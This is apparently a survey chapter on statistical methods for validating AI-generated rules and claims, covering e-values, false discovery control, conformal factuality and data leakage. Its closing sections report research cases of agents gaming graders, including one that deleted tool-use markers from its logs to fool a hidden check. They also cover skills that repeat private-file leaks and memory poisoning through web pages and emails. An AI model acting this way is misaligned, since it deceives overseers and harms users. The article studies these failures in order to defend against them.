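A developer also has to decide when to stop testing a single candidate. Checking the results after every few tasks and stopping as soon as they are convincing would save computation, but it raises the false positive rate of an ordinary significance test. At the 5% level, a developer who checks ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result will accept a worthless candidate about 19% of the time.

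E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the candidate is no better. It resembles the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the candidate is better. If it isn't, the gambler can't expect to gain, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. A developer can therefore check the results after every task and accept the candidate as soon as the e-value reaches 20, and the risk of a false acceptance will still be at most 5%.

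*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applies this to edits of an agent's instructions. Like SAGE, it counts only wins and regressions. It bets half of its total on the edit each time, so a win multiplies the total by 1.5 and a regression halves it. Eight wins with no regressions give 1.5⁸ = 25.6, which is enough to accept the edit, but seven give 17.1, which is not. With one regression, the edit needs ten wins. At the same level, SAGE's test with λ set to 1 needs only five wins and no regressions, but it is run once, after a number of tasks fixed beforehand.

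The experiments tested small Qwen2.5 models from 2024 on school mathematics problems, with 40 problems for validation. When no real improvement was available, the simpler rule, which keeps any edit that scores higher, accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of these showed no gain on a larger set of fresh problems. PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run. When the researcher planted a harmful instruction for the edits to remove, PACE accepted only the edit that removed it and needed about 18% fewer evaluations than the simpler rule.

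These results are better evidence for testing edits than for using e-values to do it. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did just as well in the main comparison, and the planted improvement was very large, about 57 percentage points for the middle-sized model. Eight wins out of 40 problems is already a gain of 20 points, so if PACE uses each problem once, it can't accept a smaller gain. The guarantee also covers one candidate at a time, not the whole run.

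### POPPER, a worked case

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses e-values to test general claims, such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2". (Interleukin-2 is an immune signalling protein.) Its system, POPPER, is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists should try to refute their theories.

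1. A language model proposes something measurable that should hold if the claim is true, along with the opposite, which should hold if the claim is false.
2. Another model call judges whether the proposed test is relevant to the claim. If it isn't, POPPER discards the test and asks for a new one.
3. An agent writes and runs code that performs the test on existing data and returns a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the claim is false.
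4. POPPER converts the p-value, p, into an e-value and multiplies the running total by it. The formula is κp^(κ−1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses beforehand. With κ at 0.5, it becomes 1/(2√p), so only p-values below 0.25 increase the total.
5. If the total reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable risk of error, POPPER accepts the claim. Otherwise it designs another test, up to a maximum number.

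Huang and colleagues report the p-values and running totals for the claim about ZAP70. The multipliers below follow from the formula with κ = 0.5. The test in the third round produced no result, and the final total matches the formula only if POPPER counted this as a p-value of 1.

| Round | What the test looked for | p-value | Multiplier | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical binding between ZAP70 and proteins in the Interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
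| 2 | Correlation between the activity of ZAP70 and of the pathway's genes across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Effects of ZAP70 variants on the pathway in immune cells | None | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 4 | Links between rare ZAP70 variants and immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

With α at 10%, the threshold is 10, so the claim passes in the fourth round. The first and third rounds stay in the calculation, and each halves the total. If POPPER dropped weak rounds like these, it could keep testing until something looked significant and then report only that.

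The guarantee depends on three conditions. First, if the main claim is false, every "opposite" that POPPER tests must be true. Second, each p-value must be valid given what the system has already seen, so the model that designs the tests sees table and column names and earlier results, but not the data. Third, the decision to stop must depend only on evidence already collected.

The condition about the opposites is the hardest to meet. In the second round, ZAP70 and the pathway's genes could be active in the same tissues because those tissues contain many immune cells, even if ZAP70 regulated nothing. The p-value would then be small even though the claim was false. Without that round, the total would be 5.8 and the claim would not have passed.

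Huang and colleagues measured how often POPPER accepts false claims by shuffling the columns of each dataset, which destroys any real relationship. They used two sets of biological claims, about Interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma, and DiscoveryBench, a collection of claims from published research in six fields. They ran POPPER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and set α to 10%.

| False claims accepted | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
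|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Fisher's method for combining p-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |

POPPER's error rate stayed close to the 10% target, and it accepted 58% to 64% of the true claims. Raising the maximum number of tests let it find more true claims without losing control of the error rate, which isn't possible with a rule based on ordinary p-values. Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, assumes a fixed number of independent tests, and it accepted far more false claims.

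The mathematics doesn't protect against bad tests, though. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 78% of the false Interleukin-2 claims. Removing the relevance check raised the error rate to about 30% on both sets of biological claims. Even this check is imperfect. It rated 85% of a sample of tests as following strongly from the claim, while human raters agreed for 77%. Among the POPPER failures the researchers examined, the largest group, at 36%, came from misinterpreted p-values, and another 17% came from tests whose result did not bear on the claim in the required way.

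### Many statements at once

POPPER's 10% applies to each claim separately. If a model writes 1,000 claims and only 20 are true, about 98 false ones could pass, along with perhaps 12 true ones, so nearly nine in ten accepted claims would be false. Developers usually want to limit this share, whose expected value statisticians call the false discovery rate.

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, do this with a procedure called e-BH. It ranks the K candidates by e-value and finds the largest k for which

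k × (the k-th largest e-value) / K ≥ 1/α.

It then accepts the top k. With 20 candidates and α at 10%, a candidate needs an e-value of at least 200 to pass alone. If five candidates each have an e-value of at least 40, all five pass, because 5 × 40 / 20 = 10, the required 1/α. The guarantee holds even if the candidates' results are correlated, which is useful when many candidates have nearly the same meaning.

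Researchers at Google DeepMind applied e-BH to statements about how other models behave, such as that a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. When language models searched for such patterns without statistical tests, an estimated 40% to 95% or more of the patterns they reported were false, depending on the method. Adding e-BH lowered this rate to around the 10% target. It also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average for the same number of queries, because half of the queries went into testing.

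K must count every candidate the loop tried, so a developer who reports only the promising ones loses the guarantee. The developer must normally also fix K, or an upper limit for it, in advance. A limit that turns out too high makes the test needlessly strict. Madras and colleagues therefore developed DISCO, which can use the number of candidates actually tested. It found more true patterns than comparable methods. The tradeoff is that, in the standard version, the model that chooses the next hypothesis receives only a coarse category for each earlier result, and DISCO stops testing a hypothesis after three rounds or once its e-value reaches 50.

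Statisticians have developed online methods for loops with no planned end. These methods set the significance level for each new test based on earlier discoveries. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) includes a computer-checked proof for one of them. It also warns that code written by a language model may accidentally train on the validation data, which produces p-values so low that no correction helps. Online methods can also be too strict for a small validation set. ZayxShawn tried one on the mathematics problems, and at the 1% level it rejected the run's only real improvement, a gain of 57 points.

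## Set a threshold from claims labelled true or false

If people label a sample of the model's output as true or false, developers don't have to run an experiment on every statement. Developers use the labels to see how high a confidence score false statements can reach, then set a threshold for everything the model writes later. This method tests whether statements are true rather than whether they are useful. Most of the research concerns factual claims in answers to questions, but the method also suits a batch of candidate rules if people can judge whether each one is correct.

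### Conformal factuality step by step

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) adapted conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses held-out examples to limit a model's error rate without assumptions about how the model works. In the resulting method, called conformal factuality, a language model splits an answer into short claims. A scoring function gives each claim a score, which should be higher the more likely the claim is to be true. The filter drops low-scoring claims, and a language model joins the rest into a new answer.

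Their best scoring function has GPT-4 answer the same question five more times and scores each claim by how many of those answers contain it. An error that the model repeats every time therefore gets a high score.

The threshold comes from a calibration set of answers whose claims people have labelled true or false. Suppose a shop's chatbot has answered a question about returning shoes, and the scores run from 0 to 1.

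| Claim | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can return shoes within 30 days | 0.95 | True |
| The shop refunds the original card | 0.80 | True |
| Return postage is free | 0.60 | False |
| The shoes must be unworn | 0.55 | True |
| Refunds take five days | 0.30 | True |

If the filter keeps only claims that score above the threshold, the lowest safe threshold for this answer is 0.60, the score of its false claim. That threshold also removes two true claims. If an answer has several false claims, the lowest safe threshold is the highest of their scores, and if it has none, the threshold can be 0.

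Now suppose the developer has 99 labelled answers and accepts a 10% risk that a filtered answer still contains a false claim.

1. Find the lowest safe threshold for each of the 99 answers.
2. Sort the 99 values from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply 99 + 1 by 0.9, which gives 90, and use the 90th smallest value as the threshold. (If the result is not a whole number, round up.)
4. In every new answer, keep only the claims that score above this threshold.

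If the 90th value is 0.82, the filter would keep only the first claim about shoes.

The new answer also has a lowest safe threshold, but we don't know what it is. If the new answer comes from the same source as the other 99, its lowest safe threshold is equally likely to be in any position when we rank all 100 from lowest to highest. There is therefore a 90% chance that it is in one of the first 90 positions and that the chosen threshold is high enough to remove every false claim from the new answer.

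It also follows that, with n labelled answers, the smallest risk the method can guarantee without deleting everything is 1/(n + 1). A 1% risk therefore requires at least 99 answers, and with exactly 99 the threshold is the largest of the 99 values. A 0.5% risk requires at least 199.

### What the guarantee covers

Mohri and Hashimoto prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, a new answer contains no false claim after filtering, where α is the accepted risk. They assume that the calibration answers and the new answer are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. This is true when all the answers come independently from the same source. The guarantee holds regardless of the quality of the scores, but if the scores were random, the filter would have to delete nearly everything.

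The probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new answers. A set of 99 may contain unusually easy or hard answers, so the filter's true success rate varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 answers into two halves, one to set the threshold and one to test it, the measured success rate had a standard deviation of about 9 points, partly because each test used only 25 answers.

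An empty answer always satisfies the guarantee because it contains no false claims. The method depends on this because, if the highest-scoring claim in an answer is false, the filter can remove it only by deleting the whole answer. But counting empty answers as successes can make the success rate misleading. Suppose the filter empties 60 of 100 answers, and 10 of the other 40 contain a false claim. The filter has met its 90% target, but a quarter of the non-empty answers contain a false claim.

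A similar problem arises when each calibration item is a single rule instead of a whole answer. The guarantee then limits the chance that the next rule is both false and kept. Suppose the limit is 10%. If one rule in twenty is false, a filter that keeps everything already meets the limit. If half the rules are false and the filter keeps 20% of all rules, up to half of the kept rules can be false. To limit the share of kept rules that are false, a developer needs to control the false discovery rate.

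### The original results

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 questions from each of three datasets. GPT-4, then a leading model, wrote the answers. The researchers checked the claims themselves with Google because they had found many errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. These are approximate results with the repetition score.

| Questions | GPT-4 answers with no false claim | After filtering | Claims removed |
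|---|---|---|---|
| Short biographies | 25–30% | 80% | Half |
| Questions typed into Google | 78% | 93% | A quarter |
| Mathematics problems | 75% | 90% | A tenth |

On biographies, the filter mostly shortened the answers instead of removing every claim. For one Romanian activist and historian, it kept his nationality, region, political activism and years of birth and death, but removed his party, campaigns and work as a historian.

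The method removes so much because a single false claim makes the whole answer count as incorrect. If an answer has ten claims, each independently 98% likely to be true, the whole answer is correct only 82% of the time. To reach 90%, each claim would have to be true about 99% of the time. Mohri and Hashimoto also tried guaranteeing only that a given fraction of the kept claims would be true, but found that this gained little.

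### Adapting the threshold to the question

A single threshold treats claims about an obscure poet and a famous president alike, although models are far less accurate about the poet. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) measured the effect on biographies written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, using Wikipedia page views to measure fame. With one threshold, the error rate varied with fame. A threshold that depended on features of the question and answer made the error rate nearly even. It kept more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones than the single threshold did.

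Two methods were designed to preserve more of each answer. The first, a learned combination of four scores, kept an average of 39% of claims on medical questions at a 10% error limit, compared with 24% for the repetition score alone. The second chooses a separate error limit for each question that should preserve at least 70% of the claims, then reports the resulting probability that the answer is free of unsupported claims. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting almost the entire answer, whereas a 63% guarantee preserved nearly all of it. The reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the measured success rates well. A reader who sees "63%" can decide to check the answer, but a 63% guarantee would be a poor standard for rules that go into an agent's memory without review.

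*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) keeps the error limit fixed and changes how the filter uses the scores. Its system, MACI, combines the scores of three language models. It multiplies the claims' combined scores together, from highest to lowest, until the product falls below a threshold, so ten fairly likely claims count as riskier than two. Each group of questions has its own threshold. The table shows the share of claims each method kept when the target was for 90% of answers to contain no false claims.

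| Method | Medical questions | Biographies | Expert questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold (Mohri and Hashimoto) | 2% | 1% | 13% |
| Threshold based on features (Cherian and colleagues) | 31% | 11% | 17%, but only 85% of answers met the standard |
| MACI | 50% | 25% | 15% |

Even with an 80% target, the original method kept a surprisingly low 2% of claims in biographies here, while Mohri and Hashimoto had kept about half. The results aren't directly comparable because the studies used different answers, labels and subjects, but the quality of the scores probably explains part of the gap. Cherian and colleagues found that the scores predicted whether claims were true less well for biographies than for medical questions. In their main experiments, they allowed up to three false claims per biography so that the filter would not delete too much.

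Uneven error across groups is easier to measure than to fix. At the 80% target, a single threshold succeeded for 74% of the least-viewed biography subjects and 85% of the most-viewed ones. On the medical questions with the highest risk of false claims, it succeeded 73% of the time. MACI uses a separate threshold for each group, which brought all three medical risk groups to 79% or 80%. But this works only for groups the developer has identified and labelled. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) points out that a score can be perfectly calibrated overall and still be badly wrong for a subgroup. Small groups also lead to strict thresholds. With nine labelled answers and a 10% limit, the threshold is the largest of the nine values, so one confident error can set it for the whole group.

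### When new questions differ from the labelled ones

The guarantee can fail if the new answers don't resemble the calibration set. Noh and colleagues tested this by calibrating MACI on easier medical questions and applying it to harder ones. With a target of 90%, it succeeded on 82–88% of answers, depending on the group. They then resampled the calibration set to resemble the new questions, which raised the range to 89–94%. In the group where resampling mattered most, the share of claims kept fell from 55% to 27%.

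Changing the model can cause the same problem even if the questions stay the same. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, used labelled GPT-4 answers to calibrate filters for small open models. The success rate often fell below the target, and with Qwen3-4B the drop was largest on mathematics. Some scoring methods seemed unaffected with one model but failed with another. The researchers conclude that developers should collect calibration data with the models they will use in practice.

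*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested smaller changes, varying the temperature and numerical precision of eight small models after calibration. Tests at the original settings substantially overstated how reliable the filters would be after these changes. If a developer switches to a cheaper, lower-precision version of a model, the old threshold may no longer be safe.

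In a harsher test, Chen and colleagues replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with false ones that a language model had written to look like its own mistakes. As the share of these false claims rose, the success rate dropped sharply. Adding a similar share to the calibration set restored the success rate but left many more answers empty, because the scores could not separate the new false claims from true ones and the threshold had to be much stricter. When the calibration set had too few of these claims, the success rate stayed below the target.

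### When the labels are wrong

Even with a perfect match, the filter guarantees only agreement with the labels, and people don't always agree on those. Chen and colleagues had two graduate students label 200 claims from biographies, and their labels matched on 73%. GPT-5-nano agreed with each student slightly more often, on 76.5% and 77%. The researchers took this as support for using the model as a labeller, but it could equally mean that the task was unclear.

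*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compared automatic labels with human ones on 900 pairs from open-domain question answering. All the automatic methods agreed with a human much less than two humans agreed with each other, and the methods made different kinds of error. Many conformal studies depend on automatic labels because a filter for rare topics may need thousands of examples. In Cherian and colleagues' medical experiment, for instance, GPT-3.5-Turbo checked each claim against a reference answer, and a language model had written many of the references. The guarantee in that experiment therefore covers agreement with the references, not medical truth.

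Random labelling errors usually make the filter too strict. If a labeller marks a high-scoring true claim as false, the safe threshold for that answer rises to that claim's score. Even a low error rate can affect many answers. If each answer has ten claims and 5% of labels are wrong at random, 40% of answers contain at least one wrong label. *IntroConformal* (2026) measured the effect of random errors on a filter for image descriptions by randomly reversing some of the calibration labels.

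| Labels reversed | Error rate against the true labels | Answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.4% | 25% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 54% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 68% |
| 15% | Below 0.1% | 77% |

*SCOPE* (2026), a similar filter for language models that choose the better of two answers, followed the same pattern. With 20% of its calibration labels reversed, it accepted almost no judgments in many of the settings tested. These results show that random labelling errors are fairly safe but make the filter reject good answers.

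Systematic errors are more dangerous. If labellers share a misconception, they will mark the corresponding false claims as true, and these claims will no longer raise the threshold. The filter will then accept too many false claims, and a test with the same labellers won't reveal the problem. *IntroConformal* acknowledges this possibility but doesn't measure it.

### False claims kept and true claims lost

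A higher threshold removes more false claims but also more true ones. Raising MACI's target on medical questions from 80% to 90% and then 95% reduced the share of claims kept from 71% to 50% and then 30%. Suppose people have labelled 1,000 claims, 800 true and 200 false. The last three columns add one point for each true claim kept and subtract 1, 4 or 10 points for each false claim kept.

| Threshold | True claims kept | False claims kept | Share of kept claims that are false | False claim costs 1 | False claim costs 4 | False claim costs 10 |
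|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 760 | 100 | 11.6% | 660 | 360 | −240 |
| 0.7 | 640 | 40 | 5.9% | 600 | 480 | 240 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 10 | 2.4% | 390 | 360 | 300 |

The best threshold depends on c, the harm a false claim does divided by the good a true one does. If the score is a well-calibrated probability that a claim is true, the filter should keep claims that score above c/(1 + c). When c is 4, the threshold is 80%.

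Sarmah, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric*, recommend a similar order of work, based on practice in financial firms. The people responsible for an application first decide how often they can accept each kind of error. Developers then find a threshold that meets those limits on labelled data and check it on separate labelled data. One method in the paper sets the threshold at the average score plus or minus a margin of error. This is unsuitable because the margin shows how precisely we know the average, but not which scores belong to false claims.

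Among true claims, the filter is most likely to remove the rare ones. A model may state an obscure fact correctly in one answer and leave it out of the next five, so the fact gets a low repetition score, just as an invented claim would. Moving the threshold can't solve this, but a score that separates true claims from false ones more clearly can.

Chen and colleagues compared ways to improve scores when the model has a reference text. Giving the scoring model the text helped the filter keep more true claims. Numerical scores worked better than yes-or-no verdicts, and averaging several scores also helped. Larger scoring models were not consistently better. On biographies, a small model trained to detect entailment did at least as well as language models with less than a hundredth of the computation. Every method still lost most of its true claims at strict targets.

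### Filtering text for training

When a model learns from its own filtered text, other things matter besides removing false claims. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (Newman, Ravichander and colleagues, 2025) compares two filters. Three small models from 2023 and 2024 wrote biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms, which the researchers split into claims.

The external filter kept a claim if another model judged that the subject's Wikipedia article supported it. The internal filter used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether a claim is true from the numbers inside a model as the model processes the claim. The researchers trained the probe on claims about other subjects, which the external filter had labelled. They then joined the surviving claims into new texts, trained the models on these texts and asked the models about new subjects. The table gives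 the share of supported claims in the answers of one model, Mistral-7B.

| Training text | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6% | 13.6% | 34.6% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% | 34.4% | 56.8% |
| The model's own text, with claims removed at random | 53.4% | 52.1% | 41.1% |
| Its own text, external filter | 69.5% | 67.5% | 60.9% |
| Its own text, internal filter | 76.6% | 70.9% | 68.8% |

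The internal filter produced the most factual models in all nine combinations of model and subject, although in one case its lead was only 0.1 points. This is surprising because the text that passed the external filter was more accurate, and the final test used the same entailment model as the external filter, which should have favoured it.

Newman and colleagues suggest that familiarity explains the result. An article may support a detail that the model has barely learned, and training on such details could teach the model to state specifics even when it hasn't learned them. Two findings fit this explanation but don't prove it. The claims that only the external filter kept were usually longer and more detailed, and the internal filter generally helped most on the rarest subjects.

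The more factual models also became much less informative. Mistral's biographies shrank from 63 claims to about 11, and it declined to answer 29% of the time instead of 1%. Removing claims at random produced about half the improvement on biographies, so much of the gain came from shorter answers and refusals. The random filter kept as many claims as the other two filters, so the rest of the gain must come from which claims those two kept.

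An earlier paper, *Knowledge Verification to Nip Hallucination in the Bud* (Wan, Huang and colleagues, 2024), also found that unfamiliar training text can do harm. The experiment gave models short multiple-choice tests on the knowledge behind each training example. Discarding the examples whose tests a model failed lowered its hallucination rate by 1 to 10 percentage points in all 12 comparisons, which covered three 7-billion-parameter models on four benchmarks. For Llama-2 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the rate fell from 64% to 54%. Replacing the answers in those examples with refusals, instead of discarding the examples, lowered it to 49%.

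### Why a detector needs false examples

The probe in Newman and colleagues' experiment was trained on both supported and unsupported claims. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that true examples alone are usually not enough to detect hallucination. In their mathematical model, a detector is given a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements, but not told which world is real. It receives the real world's true statements one at a time, in any order, and every one eventually appears. It can also check whether the language model would produce a particular statement. The detector may change its verdict on whether the model hallucinates, but it must eventually settle on the right one.

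Such a detector exists only if true statements alone would eventually identify the real world, which is possible for very few collections of worlds. Suppose a shop's model says that customers can return goods after any number of days. Perhaps there is no time limit, or perhaps there is one that the detector doesn't know. It sees only accepted returns, after 1 day, 2 days, 3 days and so on. Whenever it decides that there is no limit, the limit could be the latest day it has seen. An adversary can repeat old examples until the detector suspects a limit, then show a later return until it changes its mind, and continue forever. (The paper's own example, in which each world consists of the multiples of one number, doesn't work, because the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually identifies the world. This doesn't affect the theorem.)

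With statements labelled false, detection becomes possible for every countable collection of worlds, meaning any whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The detector can classify the model as free of hallucinations until it finds a statement labelled false that the model would produce. In the shop example, one refused return after 31 days would settle the question.

The theorem concerns a detector that must work in every possible world and has unlimited time. It doesn't rule out a detector that works well on familiar topics, and it doesn't estimate how many false examples a developer needs. Conformal factuality also needs false examples, because if every claim in the calibration set is true, the lowest safe threshold for each answer is 0 and the filter keeps everything. The false examples should resemble the errors the model will make in use, since Chen and colleagues' filters failed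 when convincing false claims were missing from the calibration set.

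## Protect the validation data and the score

A filter can follow its acceptance rule exactly and still accept false statements because its data or its score is wrong. Suppose refunds over $100 need a manager's approval, but the validation answers come from a clerk who believed the limit was $200. The filter will score a false rule about $200 above the true one about $100.

### Noisy and damaged records

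Random errors, unlike the clerk's, mainly make it harder to tell candidates apart. If a random share e of the yes-or-no answers in the validation data is wrong, a candidate with a true accuracy of p has an expected score of p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. The expected gap between two candidates is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2e. If 10% of the answers are wrong, a true difference of 10 points becomes 8. The better candidate still leads on average, but a developer needs roughly 60% more validation items to detect the difference.

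Zhang and colleagues damaged MLCopilot's past records in two ways and measured the effect on its HPO-B score. Adding noise to the recorded accuracies made some mediocre settings look like the best ones for their task, and the score fell from 81.59 to 78.54. Instead replacing 10% of the levels in the records, such as "low" or "high", with random ones reduced the score to 77.11. FLAML, a conventional tool for the same job, lost slightly more from noisy accuracies, falling from 77.84 to 73.53. The size of MLCopilot's loss is uncertain because its score with noisy accuracies had a spread of 3.25.

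MLCopilot uses past records both to write guidelines and to validate them. These tests damaged all the records, so the results don't isolate the filter's effect. Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat the tests without post-validation, so we don't know whether post-validation caught guidelines based on bad records or let more of them through. Damaging only the records used for validation, and then only those used to write guidelines, would answer this.

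Wrong feedback can also produce a false rule that raises the score. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025), a critic model reviewed another model's answers to logic puzzles. One puzzle left open whether a person was telling the truth, but the critic's feedback called for a definite answer. The optimizer then wrote a prompt that in effect banned the answer "unknown". The ban raised the score because the model was usually wrong when it gave that answer. A more accurate prompt scored lower because the model often stopped early and answered "unknown". A filter for usefulness would have kept the false rule. Comparing the critic's verdicts with the correct answers would have exposed the mistake.

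If an agent imitates its own past runs, an error in one run can cause another, which the agent then stores too. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) measured this for AgentDriver, a driving planner, by comparing it with a version whose retrieved examples contained only correct actions. The gap between them grew when the agent stored every run or selected runs loosely. With strict selection, the agent started behind but had overtaken the error-free version after about 2,000 runs. It therefore seems worth checking records before storing them, even if the memory fills more slowly.

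### Validation tasks the model has already seen

If a model saw the validation tasks and their answers in training, it may solve them whichever statement is in the prompt, so the score is weak evidence about the statement. HPO-B uses public datasets that GPT-3.5 may have seen in training. Zhang and colleagues point out that MLCopilot also did well on HyperFD, a private benchmark published after the model's training data ended. So memorization can't explain all of MLCopilot's success, although it may have helped on HPO-B.

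Removing the datasets' names from the task descriptions lowered the HPO-B score from 81.59 to 77.43, and swapping the names between tasks lowered it to 75.80, as we would expect if the model remembered results by name. But removing the names also seemed to hurt on HyperFD, where the average rank worsened from 59.74 to 68.42, and swapping the names gave a better rank than removing them. A drop without names therefore suggests leakage but doesn't prove it. A better check is to write new validation tasks of similar difficulty and see whether the model, given no candidate statement, does much better on the old ones. If it does, the developer should use the new tasks.

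Information can also leak within the loop if the program that writes candidates can read or change the validation data. *EvoSkill v2* (Huang, Nama and Alzubi, 2026) describes a system that divides the work among three agents. The first turns a user's description of a benchmark into a fixed list of training, validation and test tasks. The second attempts the tasks, and the third reads the training attempts and rewrites the second agent's instructions.

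Huang and colleagues argue that the agent that divides the tasks must not also write the instructions. An agent that did both could raise a low score by dropping the tasks it fails. If it solved 60 of 100 tasks and then dropped 20 of the 40 it failed, its score would rise from 60% to 75%. The run would look successful even though the instructions had not improved.

EvoSkill v2 therefore fixes the data split before the third agent writes anything. The software that runs the agents sends this agent only training material, so the separation doesn't depend on how the agent behaves. The researchers also put spreadsheet tasks in the same set if they shared an answer file, and checked by hand that the third agent's files contained nothing about the validation or test tasks.

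The spreadsheet results show why the separation matters. The writing agent could see the training answers, and after two rewrites the number of training tasks solved in all three attempts rose from 10 to 36 out of 57. On the 57 validation tasks, it rose only from 5 to 10. If the validation answers had leaked, the validation score could have been just as misleading as the training score. The final instructions still raised the number of successes on the test tasks from 81 to 126 in 312 attempts. EvoSkill v2 keeps every new version of the instructions instead of filtering by validation score, but a validation filter needs the same separation.

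### Scores that reward the wrong thing

Hiding the validation data doesn't help if the grader is faulty. An earlier version of EvoSkill exploited a spreadsheet benchmark that compared the values saved beside the formulas with the expected ones, without recalculating the formulas. It wrote an instruction to repair the text of a formula and never recalculate. This raised the score, but it is bad advice for anyone who needs a working spreadsheet. EvoSkill now uses a grader that recalculates every formula.

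An agent can also defeat a check that it can't see. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. In one experiment meant to reduce hallucinated tool use, a hidden check searched the agent's logs for it. One version scored highly by removing the markers of tool use from the logs, despite instructions not to change them. The hallucinations remained, but the check could no longer detect them. Developers can guard against this by recording tool use outside the agent's control and by reading some of the logs when a score jumps.

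An agent can learn to exploit a fixed evaluator, but if the evaluator changes, the scores can drift away from the real goal. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets evaluators evolve along with the agents, but adopts a new evaluator only after testing it against correct answers that don't depend on any evaluator.

Even an accurate grader can be dangerous if it measures only whether the agent completed the task. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that turn past tasks into skills for later ones. Suppose an agent sets up a project and, at the user's request, also sends private files to an outside address. If it saves the whole procedure as its standard method, it may repeat the leak for a later user who asked only for the setup.

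The researchers alternated malicious tasks with related harmless ones, then gave each agent three harmless tasks in a new session, carrying over only its saved skills. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method wrote unsafe skills, and 15 did harm in the new session. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. They would have missed this danger if they had measured only task completion. Compared with agents that saved no skills, learning raised completion of harmless tasks in 15 combinations, but it also raised completion of malicious tasks in 17.

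A strict acceptance rule can favour harmful instructions. In this experiment, SkillOpt's validation score counted a completed malicious task as a success, so its gate could accept an edit for serving the harmful goal better. SkillOpt wrote unsafe instructions, although the main judge found no harm from them in the new session. The first version of EvoSkill did harm in 25% to 31% of the new-session tasks. This may be because EvoSkill learns from failures, and refusing a malicious task counted as a failure here.

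Mao and colleagues propose SafeEvolve, which scores safety separately from usefulness. When an agent writes a skill, one model marks the unsafe passages and another deletes or narrows them. SafeEvolve also withdraws skills that later lead to harm. A second version, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a repair only if the repaired skill still works on a set of harmless tasks. The table gives the results in the new session for one agent, averaged over two learning methods.

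| Protection | Tasks with harm | Tasks that retrieved an unsafe skill | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 35.3% | 53.3% |
| Same controls, usefulness only | 8.0% | 30.7% | 72.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 8.7% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 11.3% | 52.0% |

Most of the reduction in harm didn't require a safety score. Each row covers 150 task runs, and harm occurred in 32 runs without protection, 12 with the usefulness controls and 6 with SafeEvolve. The difference between 12 and 6 could be due to chance. The safety score had a clearer effect on how often the agent retrieved unsafe skills. This matters because a retrieved skill could still do harm on a different task. SafeEvolve also made the agent much less useful in the new session, while SafeEvolve-UP avoided most of that loss.

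The choice of score matters for prompts too. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, let GPT-4.1 improve its own prompt using 100 harmful requests. The share of new harmful requests it fulfilled rose by up to 18 percentage points when the score measured only correctness, but didn't rise above the initial 7% when a reward model scored its answers for helpfulness. The helpfulness score seems to have rewarded safety as well. Developers shouldn't rely on this side effect. They can measure harm separately and reject any candidate that increases it, whatever its task score.

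### Poisoned records and validation items

Attackers can plant misleading material. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, tested attacks hidden in content that agents read during normal work, such as web pages and emails. On average, about half of the attacks on two agents succeeded. The researchers note that agents typically store what they decide to remember without any check, and that defences against malicious instructions in a prompt missed many of these attacks. A check based on success can make things worse, because if an agent treats every step that ran without an error as validated, each use of a poisoned procedure seems to confirm it.

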